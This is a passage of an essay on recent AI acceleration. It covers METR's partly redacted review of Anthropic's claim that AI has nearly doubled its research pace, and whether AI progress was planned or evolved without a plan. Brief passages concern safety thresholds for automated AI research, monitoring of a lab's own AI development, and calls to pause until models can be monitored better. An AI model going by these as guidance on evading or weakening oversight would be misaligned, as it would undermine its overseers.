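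Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His explanation suggests that particular methods or ways of using AI matter, though not how much, because there would be little to hide if the main cause were that everyone used Claude for coding.

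METR depends on donations rather than fees from AI companies, but it needs their cooperation for future assessments, and it noted that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Because of the redactions, critics can test only the part of the argument that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. According to Rodriguez, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but outsiders cannot evaluate the main reasons.

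The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company stated publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at two years' progress in one year, and planned to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by that point.

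METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then declared the threshold crossed in its latest share-sale filing, citing the current pace and its expectations for its next models. The statement goes against Anthropic's interest in avoiding its own costly safety requirements, though a company selling shares also benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. It is only partly independent confirmation, because it draws on largely the same internal data as METR's review.

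### Tasks with clear answers

AECI measures how well models do on problems that are easy to score. Much of Anthropic's research, such as deciding which of several unclear results deserves a large training run, is harder to score. METR also doubts whether progress on such work has doubled. AECI's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too, so the few hard questions that remain can greatly affect the estimated trend.

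The resulting error could be in either direction. METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A test may have too few questions at that level to show the change.

### A loop, a jump or a slow start

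One large improvement can steepen a straight line fitted to benchmark scores, even if progress runs at the same pace before and after it. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord thinks this explains part of METR's result. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run tends to bring a single jump in ability. Ord attributes about half a year of the 1.9 years' worth of progress that Anthropic made in one year to the larger run, which leaves ordinary progress about 1.4 times as fast as before.

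Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, with Mythos Preview as the newest model, depend heavily on when growth is assumed to have sped up. The company estimated that growth on its index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year if it began with Opus 4.6, released in February. A single high score soon after the assumed starting point can make the estimated growth much steeper.

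Ord's explanation and METR's finding on compute can both be true. A company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate while the compute behind its best models rises in steps, because the company trains a very large model only occasionally. If one such step came just after October 2025, the scores would jump without any lasting change in the growth of compute.

The newer internal models are evidence against a jump being the whole explanation. Thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If progress had returned to its old rate after Mythos, three later models should have done little to raise the estimate. Those models could still have benefited from further large runs, and Ord's own figure of 1.4 is consistent with a real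 acceleration alongside the jump.

The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic was behind OpenAI for part of 2024 and 2025, and a company that is catching up can improve quickly by adopting what others have already shown to work. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. For the first explanation to account for the whole drop, Anthropic's true earlier pace would have to be about 36 per cent higher than METR measured.

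Epoch's public index fits fairly well with the idea of catching up, since the frontier was still rising at a steady 14 points a year in November 2026. But the index leaves out Anthropic's latest internal models. Karthik Tadepalli also examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but according to Rodriguez he came away convinced.

The temporary boost from moving compute into reinforcement learning may also have contributed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the fast growth of METR's time horizon to this boost and predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic could have made such a shift without its total compute growing any faster. METR saw compute figures for each area of training, so it was well placed to notice a shift, but outsiders cannot check for one themselves.

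Supporters of a strengthening loop can point to signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen again recently. METR also found no strong evidence that limits on methods, data or chips would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, now considers that forecast seriously wrong. He based this revision on METR's findings and added no new measurements.

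The evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, with AI as one of its causes. The evidence that AI's contribution is still growing is much weaker, because a constant amount of help from AI, combined with one very large training run and a slow starting period, would produce a similar chart.

### Data that would separate the readings

Anthropic's scores over the next year should help tell the explanations apart, because they lead to different expectations. The figures below measure progress in years at Anthropic's earlier pace and assume that METR's figure of 1.9 is right for the year to October 2026.

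| Explanation | Progress in the year to October 2027 | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help keeps growing | well over 2 years' worth | larger efficiency gains each quarter |
| AI's help stays about constant | about 1.9 | steady efficiency gains, above those of 2024 |
| One jump from a larger run, by Ord's estimate | about 1.4 without another such run | little extra speed in models trained with fixed compute |
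| A slow earlier period | about 1.9, with no further rise | a pace similar to that of other leading companies |

Anthropic could separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods by training a small model every three months with its latest methods and the same amount of compute. A jump that came only from the size of Mythos would not appear in the small models' results. Publishing each result as a ratio to the first would reveal the rate of improvement without revealing the methods. It would also show whether efficiency has grown by close to the 45-fold a year that a doubled pace seems to require.

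To measure how much AI contributes, a laboratory could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or the previous one for several months, with the same chips for every team. It would compare how much each group's discoveries improved a standard training run, not how much code each group wrote. The teams with the older model would work more slowly, and the groups could not share ideas with each other until the trial ended. Repeating the trial at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether the gains depend on something specific to Anthropic.

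## The view that AI progress evolved without a plan

Compute, methods and money have reinforced one another for more than a decade. Someone may have planned this, or AI progress may have evolved as many people pursued separate aims and kept what worked. Writers also describe a single trained model as evolved or grown, which is a different claim.

### A grown model and an unplanned field

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of very capable AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Engineers write an ordinary, readable program to train it. According to *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the book's website, that program only adjusts the model's numbers, using a procedure called gradient descent. Engineers choose the data, the network's layout and the measure of error, but they don't choose the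 resulting numbers and can explain very few of them.

All of this could happen inside a planned programme. A government could set a goal, appoint a director and demand a trained model by a certain date, just as a breeder can plan a new variety of wheat without choosing its genes. Conversely, engineers specify a chip's circuits in great detail, yet the chip industry as a whole may have had no planner.

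People also had to invent the training procedure. According to *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, on the same website, nobody in the twentieth century knew how to make gradient descent work on a network with several layers. The field's history, rather than the way a model learns, would show whether anyone directed the search for such techniques.

### Theories of technological evolution

Darwin's theory requires variation among individuals, selection of some over others, and inheritance of the survivors' traits. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works in a similar way. People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. A blind search can still be systematic, as when someone tries every key on a ring in order without knowing which will fit.

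Psychologists still dispute the theory. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) suggests that both sides failed to define their terms. It defines blindness as a matter of degree, based on how likely an idea is to occur to someone, how useful it proves, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand.

In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla applied evolution to human-made objects. He argued that every such object descends from earlier ones and that societies keep only some of the many variants people produce. The computer scientist Alan Dix argues that Basalla treats components in isolation and overlooks what happens when people combine them.

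The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that inventors make new kinds of technology by combining existing parts, and that the results become parts for later inventions. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he accepts that variation and selection improve existing technologies such as the helicopter, but denies that they explain radically new ones. The jet engine, for example, did not come from accumulated changes to the piston engine. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur (2009) argues that the order of discovery therefore matters, because people would have built different things from the same technologies if they had appeared in a different order.

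Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a program that combined simple logic circuits and kept the useful ones. According to Arthur's *Combinatorial Evolution* (2016), a circuit for adding binary digits appeared after 32,000 steps, and circuits for adding longer numbers followed quickly. The researchers set the goals by deciding in advance which functions counted as useful, but they did not plan how the program would reach them.

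Progress may speed up without a planner because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs are useless, but one good combination can make several more possible. Reasoning models fit this pattern, because they combined large pre-trained models, reinforcement learning and checkable problems, all of which had existed for years.

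However, Arthur's theory doesn't predict when such a burst will happen or how large it will be. *An -ology of technology*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, questions what the theory does predict, since hardly anyone doubted that technologies come from earlier ones.

The science writer Matt Ridley reached a wider public with *How Innovation Works* (2020). In an Oxford lecture, Ridley (2020) said that aircraft designers since the Wright brothers have adapted earlier designs and discarded the ones that failed. He compared technology to the English language, which its speakers created without anyone designing it. According to Econlib's review of the book, the main dispute is over steering innovation. Ridley's opponents believe someone in charge can steer it towards a goal, while he thinks such steering loses at least as many opportunities as it gains.

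### Goals that mislead

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that setting an ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it. Their main evidence is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a picture, the site produced slightly altered versions of it, and the visitor chose again. Anyone could publish a result for others to build on.

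Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that visitors bred recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars, though they had almost never been trying to. His team then gave an automatic search a target image and had it favour pictures that resembled the target. The search failed on all but the simplest targets. The skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, so a search for skulls would have discarded them. Stanley gives vacuum tubes as a historical parallel. The first electronic computers relied on these radio parts, but someone setting out to build a computer would have had little reason to start with them.

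The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, which had to reach one particular image, while the visitors could succeed with any recognisable picture. It still shows why a goal can be a poor guide when the intermediate steps look nothing like it.

The book's chapter on AI, *Case Study 2* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015), argues that researchers held the field back by judging work on its performance and its apparent progress towards human-level AI. The following decade counts against this argument, because AI improved quickly while researchers pursued benchmark scores more intensely than ever. But some of the most important steps came from people with nearer goals than human-level AI. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, tested the transformer on translation. Work towards a modest, measurable goal can produce a stepping stone to something the researchers were not looking for.

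### What varies and what survives in AI

The terms of the theory correspond fairly easily to the working life of the field.

| | In living things | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | mutation and recombination of genes | new designs, datasets and training methods, in papers and code |
| Selection | survival and reproduction | experiments, benchmarks, customers and investors |
| Inheritance | genes | copied methods, shared code and models, staff who change employers |

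A researcher changes a training method, tests it on a small model and keeps the new version if the error falls. If the method also works on a large model, other laboratories copy it from a paper or hire someone who knows it. When former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, they brought their experience of building GPT-3 with them.

Unlike genes, methods pass easily between unrelated lines of work. For example, developers used the transformer for images as well as text. Selection also works at different speeds, because developers can test a model on a benchmark within hours, whereas customers may take months to judge it and care about other qualities. If developers copy whatever raises a benchmark score, tricks that help only on the test will spread along with real improvements.

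Few writers explicitly apply this theory to the history of AI. Stanley and Lehman did so before large language models existed, and Lehman later discussed stepping stones towards more general AI on the podcast Thinking Machines. In a London speech reported by the Rational Optimist Society, Ridley described AI systems as competing species that will keep one another in check, but this claim is mostly about AI's future rather than how the field reached its present state. The most direct statement of the view is Kelley's *AI Stands for Accidental Innovation*, a blog post by an innovation consultant that relies heavily on Nvidia's good luck. Assessing the view seriously requires combining the general theories with detailed histories, and the history of graphics chips is the best case.

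### From video games to AlexNet

Researchers had most of the ideas behind modern neural networks long before they had suitable computers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust a multi-layer network, to 1963 and notes that it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had used it to train a network to process images. But ordinary processors, or CPUs, carry out complex instructions one after another and exchange data with memory through a narrow channel. Large neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications, and the channel could not carry data fast enough for them.

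Some researchers recognised the problem at the time and wrote essays in the 1980s calling for machines that do many calculations at once. Several groups built specialised hardware in that decade and the next, but most of the machines that went into use were better suited to programs based on logical rules than to neural networks. Custom chips were also very expensive to improve, and without a consumer market they had too few buyers to fund the improvements.

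Video games created a market for parallel chips. A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen showing 60 frames a second needs about 124 million pixel colours every second. The chip can compute most of them independently by running the same short program on different data. It also multiplies lists of coordinates by matrices to rotate and move objects in the scene. In *Fate, part 5*, Perlin recalls that the popularity of games created an industry devoted to making cheap chips for such operations.

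A neural network needs much the same arithmetic. In a simple layer, each output before any further processing is

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where the *x*'s are the inputs and the *w*'s are adjustable weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer needs a million multiplications. No output has to wait for another, so a graphics chip (GPU) can calculate many of them together.

Researchers were experimenting with neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs) in 2004. At first they had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a version of the C programming language.

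Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used CUDA to train AlexNet, a network of eight layers and 60 million parameters, in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto entry missed the right answer on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Other groups soon adopted the approach. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, while work a year later did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

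Hooker lists several neural networks that were trained on graphics chips before AlexNet. AlexNet's success depended on gamers who wanted better pictures, a chip maker that wanted more uses for its products, contest organisers who had collected labelled photographs, and three researchers who believed in neural networks. None of these groups directed the others. A funder looking for the best way to support neural networks in the 1990s would probably not have chosen video games.

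The history of AlexNet shows that AI could advance without a plan, but not that a plan would have done worse. Earlier attempts at specialised hardware failed largely for lack of money, so a patient funder might have succeeded sooner. Historians also forget the many chips that were never put to a second use. Prospect's *How video games wrote the future* (2025) calls games the driving force behind the AI revolution, which gives too little credit to the research and data that made the chips useful.

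### The hardware lottery

Hooker says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that for decades this favored programs built from logical rules, which suited the programming languages LISP and Prolog. Neural networks lagged behind until chips made for video games provided hardware that suited them.

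A successful idea then influences the design of the next chips. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, which the maker can recover only if the chip stays in use long enough. Makers therefore design chips for models that already earn money, which makes it harder to try anything different. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs. But they ran very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips because engineers had tuned both so closely to matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, whose success could discourage chip makers from supporting text diffusion, another way to generate language.

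The transformer may have won partly by this kind of luck, since it keeps parallel chips busy, unlike a recurrent network. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that luck was not the only reason, because the transformer also had an advantage when they counted arithmetic operations instead of hours. But researchers may have neglected large recurrent networks partly because these ran poorly on the chips available. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

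Researchers can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. To the extent that chip makers and AI developers now work this way, the fit between algorithms and chips is coming to depend less on luck and more on joint design.

Hooker's argument also implies that some of the apparent effect of more computing power came from a good match between chips and methods. A count of operations gives each one equal weight, but a graphics chip can run at full speed only on methods that suit it.

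### Foresight and Nvidia's investment

Researchers choose experiments using theories, earlier results and a sense of what is promising. Prospect's *Why evolution is better than design*, a review of Ridley's earlier work, objects that in human affairs "adaptations are often intentional rather than random". *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell, offers the reply that people's expectations themselves survived from earlier trial and error, so foresight is stored experience.

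That reply would prevent any amount of foresight from being evidence against blind variation, because it counts every correct forecast as the product of past trials. A more useful test is how much developers knew before particular decisions. Scaling laws gave them a fair idea of what they would gain from more chips. They knew much less about new methods, which is why they used so much of their compute on experiments. Developers therefore increased compute largely on purpose, while their search for methods was closer to what Campbell described.

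Gabora (2013) bases a different objection on the sketches for Picasso's *Guernica*. Each sketch changed how the artist judged the next, so the sketches never competed under one standard the way members of a generation do. In AI, too, a success changes what people look for. After the first reasoning models, for instance, laboratories valued problems with checkable answers much more highly. Dozens of laboratories working at once are more like a population than one artist is, but they constantly read one another's results, so Gabora's objection still partly applies.

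Nvidia is harder to fit to this view. It spent years preparing for new uses of its chips and deliberately funded CUDA long before the software had a large market, so luck alone is a poor explanation for its success. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later bet heavily on AI "when no one else did", according to the Hoover Institution's introduction to an interview with the journalist Stephen Witt.

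Nvidia released CUDA five years before AlexNet and offered it for many kinds of scientific and engineering calculations. The company made neural networks central to its strategy only after researchers had shown how well they ran on its chips. The investment was partly sighted under Simonton's definition, because Huang intended the chips to do more than render graphics but did not know in 2007 which use would matter most.

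The Spectator's *For better for worse* (2015) makes a related point about Ridley's claim that his Apple laptop evolved. Many people invented its parts over many versions, but Apple still designed the laptop. Both descriptions can be true, because Apple chose how to combine parts that came from a sequence of inventions nobody planned.

The same reply applies to AI. Nvidia had a plan for CUDA and the Toronto researchers had one for AlexNet, but neither plan covered the whole field. Planning the whole field would have required foreseeing how games, chips, photographs and neural networks would fit together, and having some control over the people working on each. Nobody had that in 2012. The reply is weaker for recent years. A few companies have bought most of the chips, and each has run experiments and trained leading models under one management, so their plans now cover much more of the process.

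## The view that AI progress was designed

The companies that now buy most of the chips may have been following a plan for longer than the history of graphics chips suggests. On this view, a few people saw by about 2017 that much larger computers would determine how AI developed. They raised the money to build them, then trained models whose performance they could partly calculate in advance. The best evidence for this view is what they wrote before they knew the results.

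### OpenAI's decision to scale

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who helped fund it. Many of their emails became public after Musk sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released through the court and those OpenAI published in its own defence, including a large set in OpenAI (2024).

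In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters of chips "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind and attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Large clusters had previously been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which let them run experiments about 100 times as large as one machine could run in a similar time.

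A month later, Sutskever argued that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Important ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and to increase hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Vaswani and colleagues had published the transformer the month before, and Kaplan and colleagues would not publish their scaling laws for another two and a half years.

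Donations could not cover what OpenAI expected to need. According to Fortune (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, while OpenAI says it concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, writing in December 2018, after he had left the board, that even several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

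In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would spend billions on computing and staff. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called the sum "merely petty cash" compared with what the laboratory would need.

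OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and showing that it had needed investors helped its legal case. But the emails also contain forecasts that look poor today, which a company trying to prove its foresight would probably have left out. Readers can check the July 2017 email against what followed.

| Sutskever's expectation in July 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hardware spending has to grow exponentially | The cost of frontier training runs rose about 3.5-fold a year |
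| Deep-learning hardware speeds up tenfold a year for four to five years | Chips in large training runs became about 1.4 times as fast each year from 2018 |
| Convincing chatbots within three years | OpenAI released ChatGPT after five |
| Robotics "completely solved" within three years | OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021 |
| The right algorithm comes from AI agents competing in a simulation | Developers trained language models on text |

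He was right that compute would matter, but chips improved far more slowly than he expected, so most of the growth in compute came from developers buying more of them. He was also wrong about the method. In January 2018 Greg Brockman still described self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with one another, as OpenAI's credible path. Altman's update to Musk that December covered the video game Dota 2 and robot hands before language, where he hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later. Its leaders had planned to scale up some line of research, but they learned which one only by pursuing several.

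### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error

Scaling laws later let developers plan individual models. A laboratory can afford only one attempt at its largest run, so it can't adjust the settings by trial and error at full size. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed training methods that behaved the same way at every size, and used small models to forecast how the large one would perform.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI used a set of its own program code that was not in the training data. Researchers measured the final loss of smaller models on this code, none of them trained with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

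*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*,

where *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the error that no amount of compute would remove. They then read off the loss at GPT-4's compute.

Suppose, for example, that three test runs use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, and their losses are 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.8, and the second lowered it by half as much, 0.4. If the pattern holds, the two remaining hundredfold increases will lower it by 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a forecast loss of 1.1 for the full run. If the full run costs $100 million, the largest test costs about $10,000.

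OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the real run had started, without looking at partial results, and reported that the forecast matched the final loss with high accuracy. It published a chart but did not give the size of the error or the fitted values of *a*, *b* and *c*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recovered the data from the chart with image-recognition software and found that the smallest model had used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. Outsiders can therefore see that the points lie close to the curve, but they must rely on OpenAI's statement that it made the forecast in advance.

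OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. If *p* is a model's chance of solving a problem, the average of −ln *p* fell roughly as a power of compute. A 10 per cent chance gives a value of 2.3, and a 50 per cent chance gives 0.69. The smaller models used for this forecast had up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training ended. It showed results for the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

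This exercise leaves out the 15 hardest problems. When small models never solve a problem, their measured success rate is zero, which has no logarithm. The method can therefore forecast how an existing ability will improve, but not when a model will first succeed at something all smaller models fail at. It can also wrongly predict whether larger models will do better or worse. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its result, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

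OpenAI did not claim to have forecast GPT-4's best-known result, a score among the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored among the bottom 10 per cent. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on a fixed portion of OpenAI's code as about 0.99 and GPT-4's as about 0.91. Nobody could have worked out from that difference of 0.08 that the newer model would pass the exam. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that new abilities may appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but that he does not know which.

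### Choosing a model before paying for it

A company can use the same kind of fit to decide what to build. It trains models of several sizes at each of several small budgets, notes which size gives the lowest loss for each budget, and extends the trend to the budget it is considering. With a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the best model would have about 290 billion parameters and need 5.8 trillion tokens of text. Training it would take about 1,300 chips three months if each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.91 for this budget, and doubling the budget would lower the loss by only 0.011. The company can therefore decide whether the improvement is worth the price before it orders chips.

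This is ordinary engineering, much like calculating the load on a bridge, and it helps explain why investors would pay for a training run of unprecedented size. But careful planning can still rely on a wrong formula. Developers who followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on model size planned models several times too big. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their equations would contradict each other far beyond the sizes they had tested.

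### ImageNet, custom chips and public money

Some of the deliberate acts came from outside the companies training language models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind AlexNet's success. Around 2007, when most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms, she decided that computer vision needed far more data. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, collected photographs from the web and paid tens of thousands of online workers to check the labels. The collection eventually held about 14 million images.

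From 2010, a yearly contest using part of ImageNet gave the field a common target. The winning entry's error rate fell from about 28 per cent in the first year to below 4 per cent in 2015, with the largest drop when AlexNet won. Li deliberately set the standard for comparing methods, but she did not choose the winner, and most early entrants did not use neural networks. Her plan is therefore good evidence that the process of selecting methods was designed, but weaker evidence that the methods themselves were.

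Google's custom chips fit the view more closely, because engineers built them for neural networks from the start. In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data centres' computing capacity if people used its voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised their speech. It designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in about 15 months and had it running in 2015. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that the chip ran trained networks on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and GPUs of its generation. A second version, announced that year, could also train networks. Even so, Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained the first transformer on eight Nvidia GPUs.

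Governments had been paying for the research much longer. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that the state, besides correcting market failures, takes early risks that private investors avoid until those risks have fallen. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on publicly funded work on the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri. Neural networks also fit her argument. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies heavily on public money, began to support a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton when few companies were interested. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students built AlexNet.

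Without patient public funding, there might have been no one to try neural networks on the new chips. But public funders also supported rule-based programs and many other approaches, and their officials did not know which would succeed. Funding many approaches and waiting for results maintains variety, which the evolutionary view also requires. Mazzucato's argument is better evidence of who bore the risk than of anyone having foreseen the result.

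### Goals with dates

A dated goal is a better test of planning because people can compare it with the outcome. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core of the company's research programme. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports that he also said "we may totally fail at this goal".

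OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

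The definition is easy to satisfy because it includes no success rate and allows any amount of human help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that by October its agents completed 35 per cent of such tasks on their own, up from 13 per cent in March. That is rapid progress in the direction Altman had announced, but many employers would consider that rate too low for a human intern. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, concludes that OpenAI has automated carrying out research more than choosing what to research.

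Nobody can judge the second goal yet, and its wording has softened. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff. A company could meet that description without having an AI system that anyone would call a researcher.

People still seem to be directing AI progress. In interviews summarised in a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mostly to people. Pachocki attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. He helped direct that investment, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral source.

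His proposals also show that OpenAI can slow its own work but needs its rivals' agreement to slow the field. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown just as OpenAI announced its intern. In November he proposed that developers agree on a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better.

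### The bets that failed

OpenAI's success makes its move from research to products look more planned than it was. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki divided the company's history into three stages: research towards AGI, then products, then making AI available to everyone. In 2019, however, OpenAI was concentrating on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

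Other organisations also had clear goals, capable staff and plenty of money.

| Bet | What its backers put in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, from 1984 | decades of writing common-sense rules by hand | no generally intelligent program |
| IBM's Watson Health, from 2015 | about $4 billion in acquisitions | IBM sold most of it in 2022 |
| General Motors' Cruise robotaxis, from 2016 | over $10 billion | the company stopped funding them in December 2024 |
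| Argo AI's self-driving cars, from 2016 | billions from Ford and Volkswagen | closed in 2022 |
| Inflection AI's chatbot, from 2022 | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) mentions OpenAI's plans for robotics, video, wearable devices, shopping agents and "an ill-fated social network".

If 20 organisations each back a different approach with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. The winner will have old emails in which its staff predicted its success, even if it succeeded by luck. One successful organisation with a plan is therefore weak evidence that planning caused the success.

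This objection applies less to the bet on scale than to the story of any one company. Scaling laws gave numerical forecasts that later runs could contradict, and many developers found that larger models trained on more text had lower loss. Inflection failed as a business, but its last large model came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests, so its technical bet largely succeeded.

However, scale did not determine which company would lead. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 GPUs, over 160 times as many as OpenAI. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did get far more money. Google had more money too, along with its own chips and the inventors of the transformer, but OpenAI was the company that released ChatGPT.

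## How AI compares with planned technology programmes

OpenAI, Google and the companies whose bets failed all had plans, but none of them directed the whole field. Governments and industries have sometimes tried to direct a whole technology. Six of those attempts show how much managers can decide in advance and how much they still have to discover by trying.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

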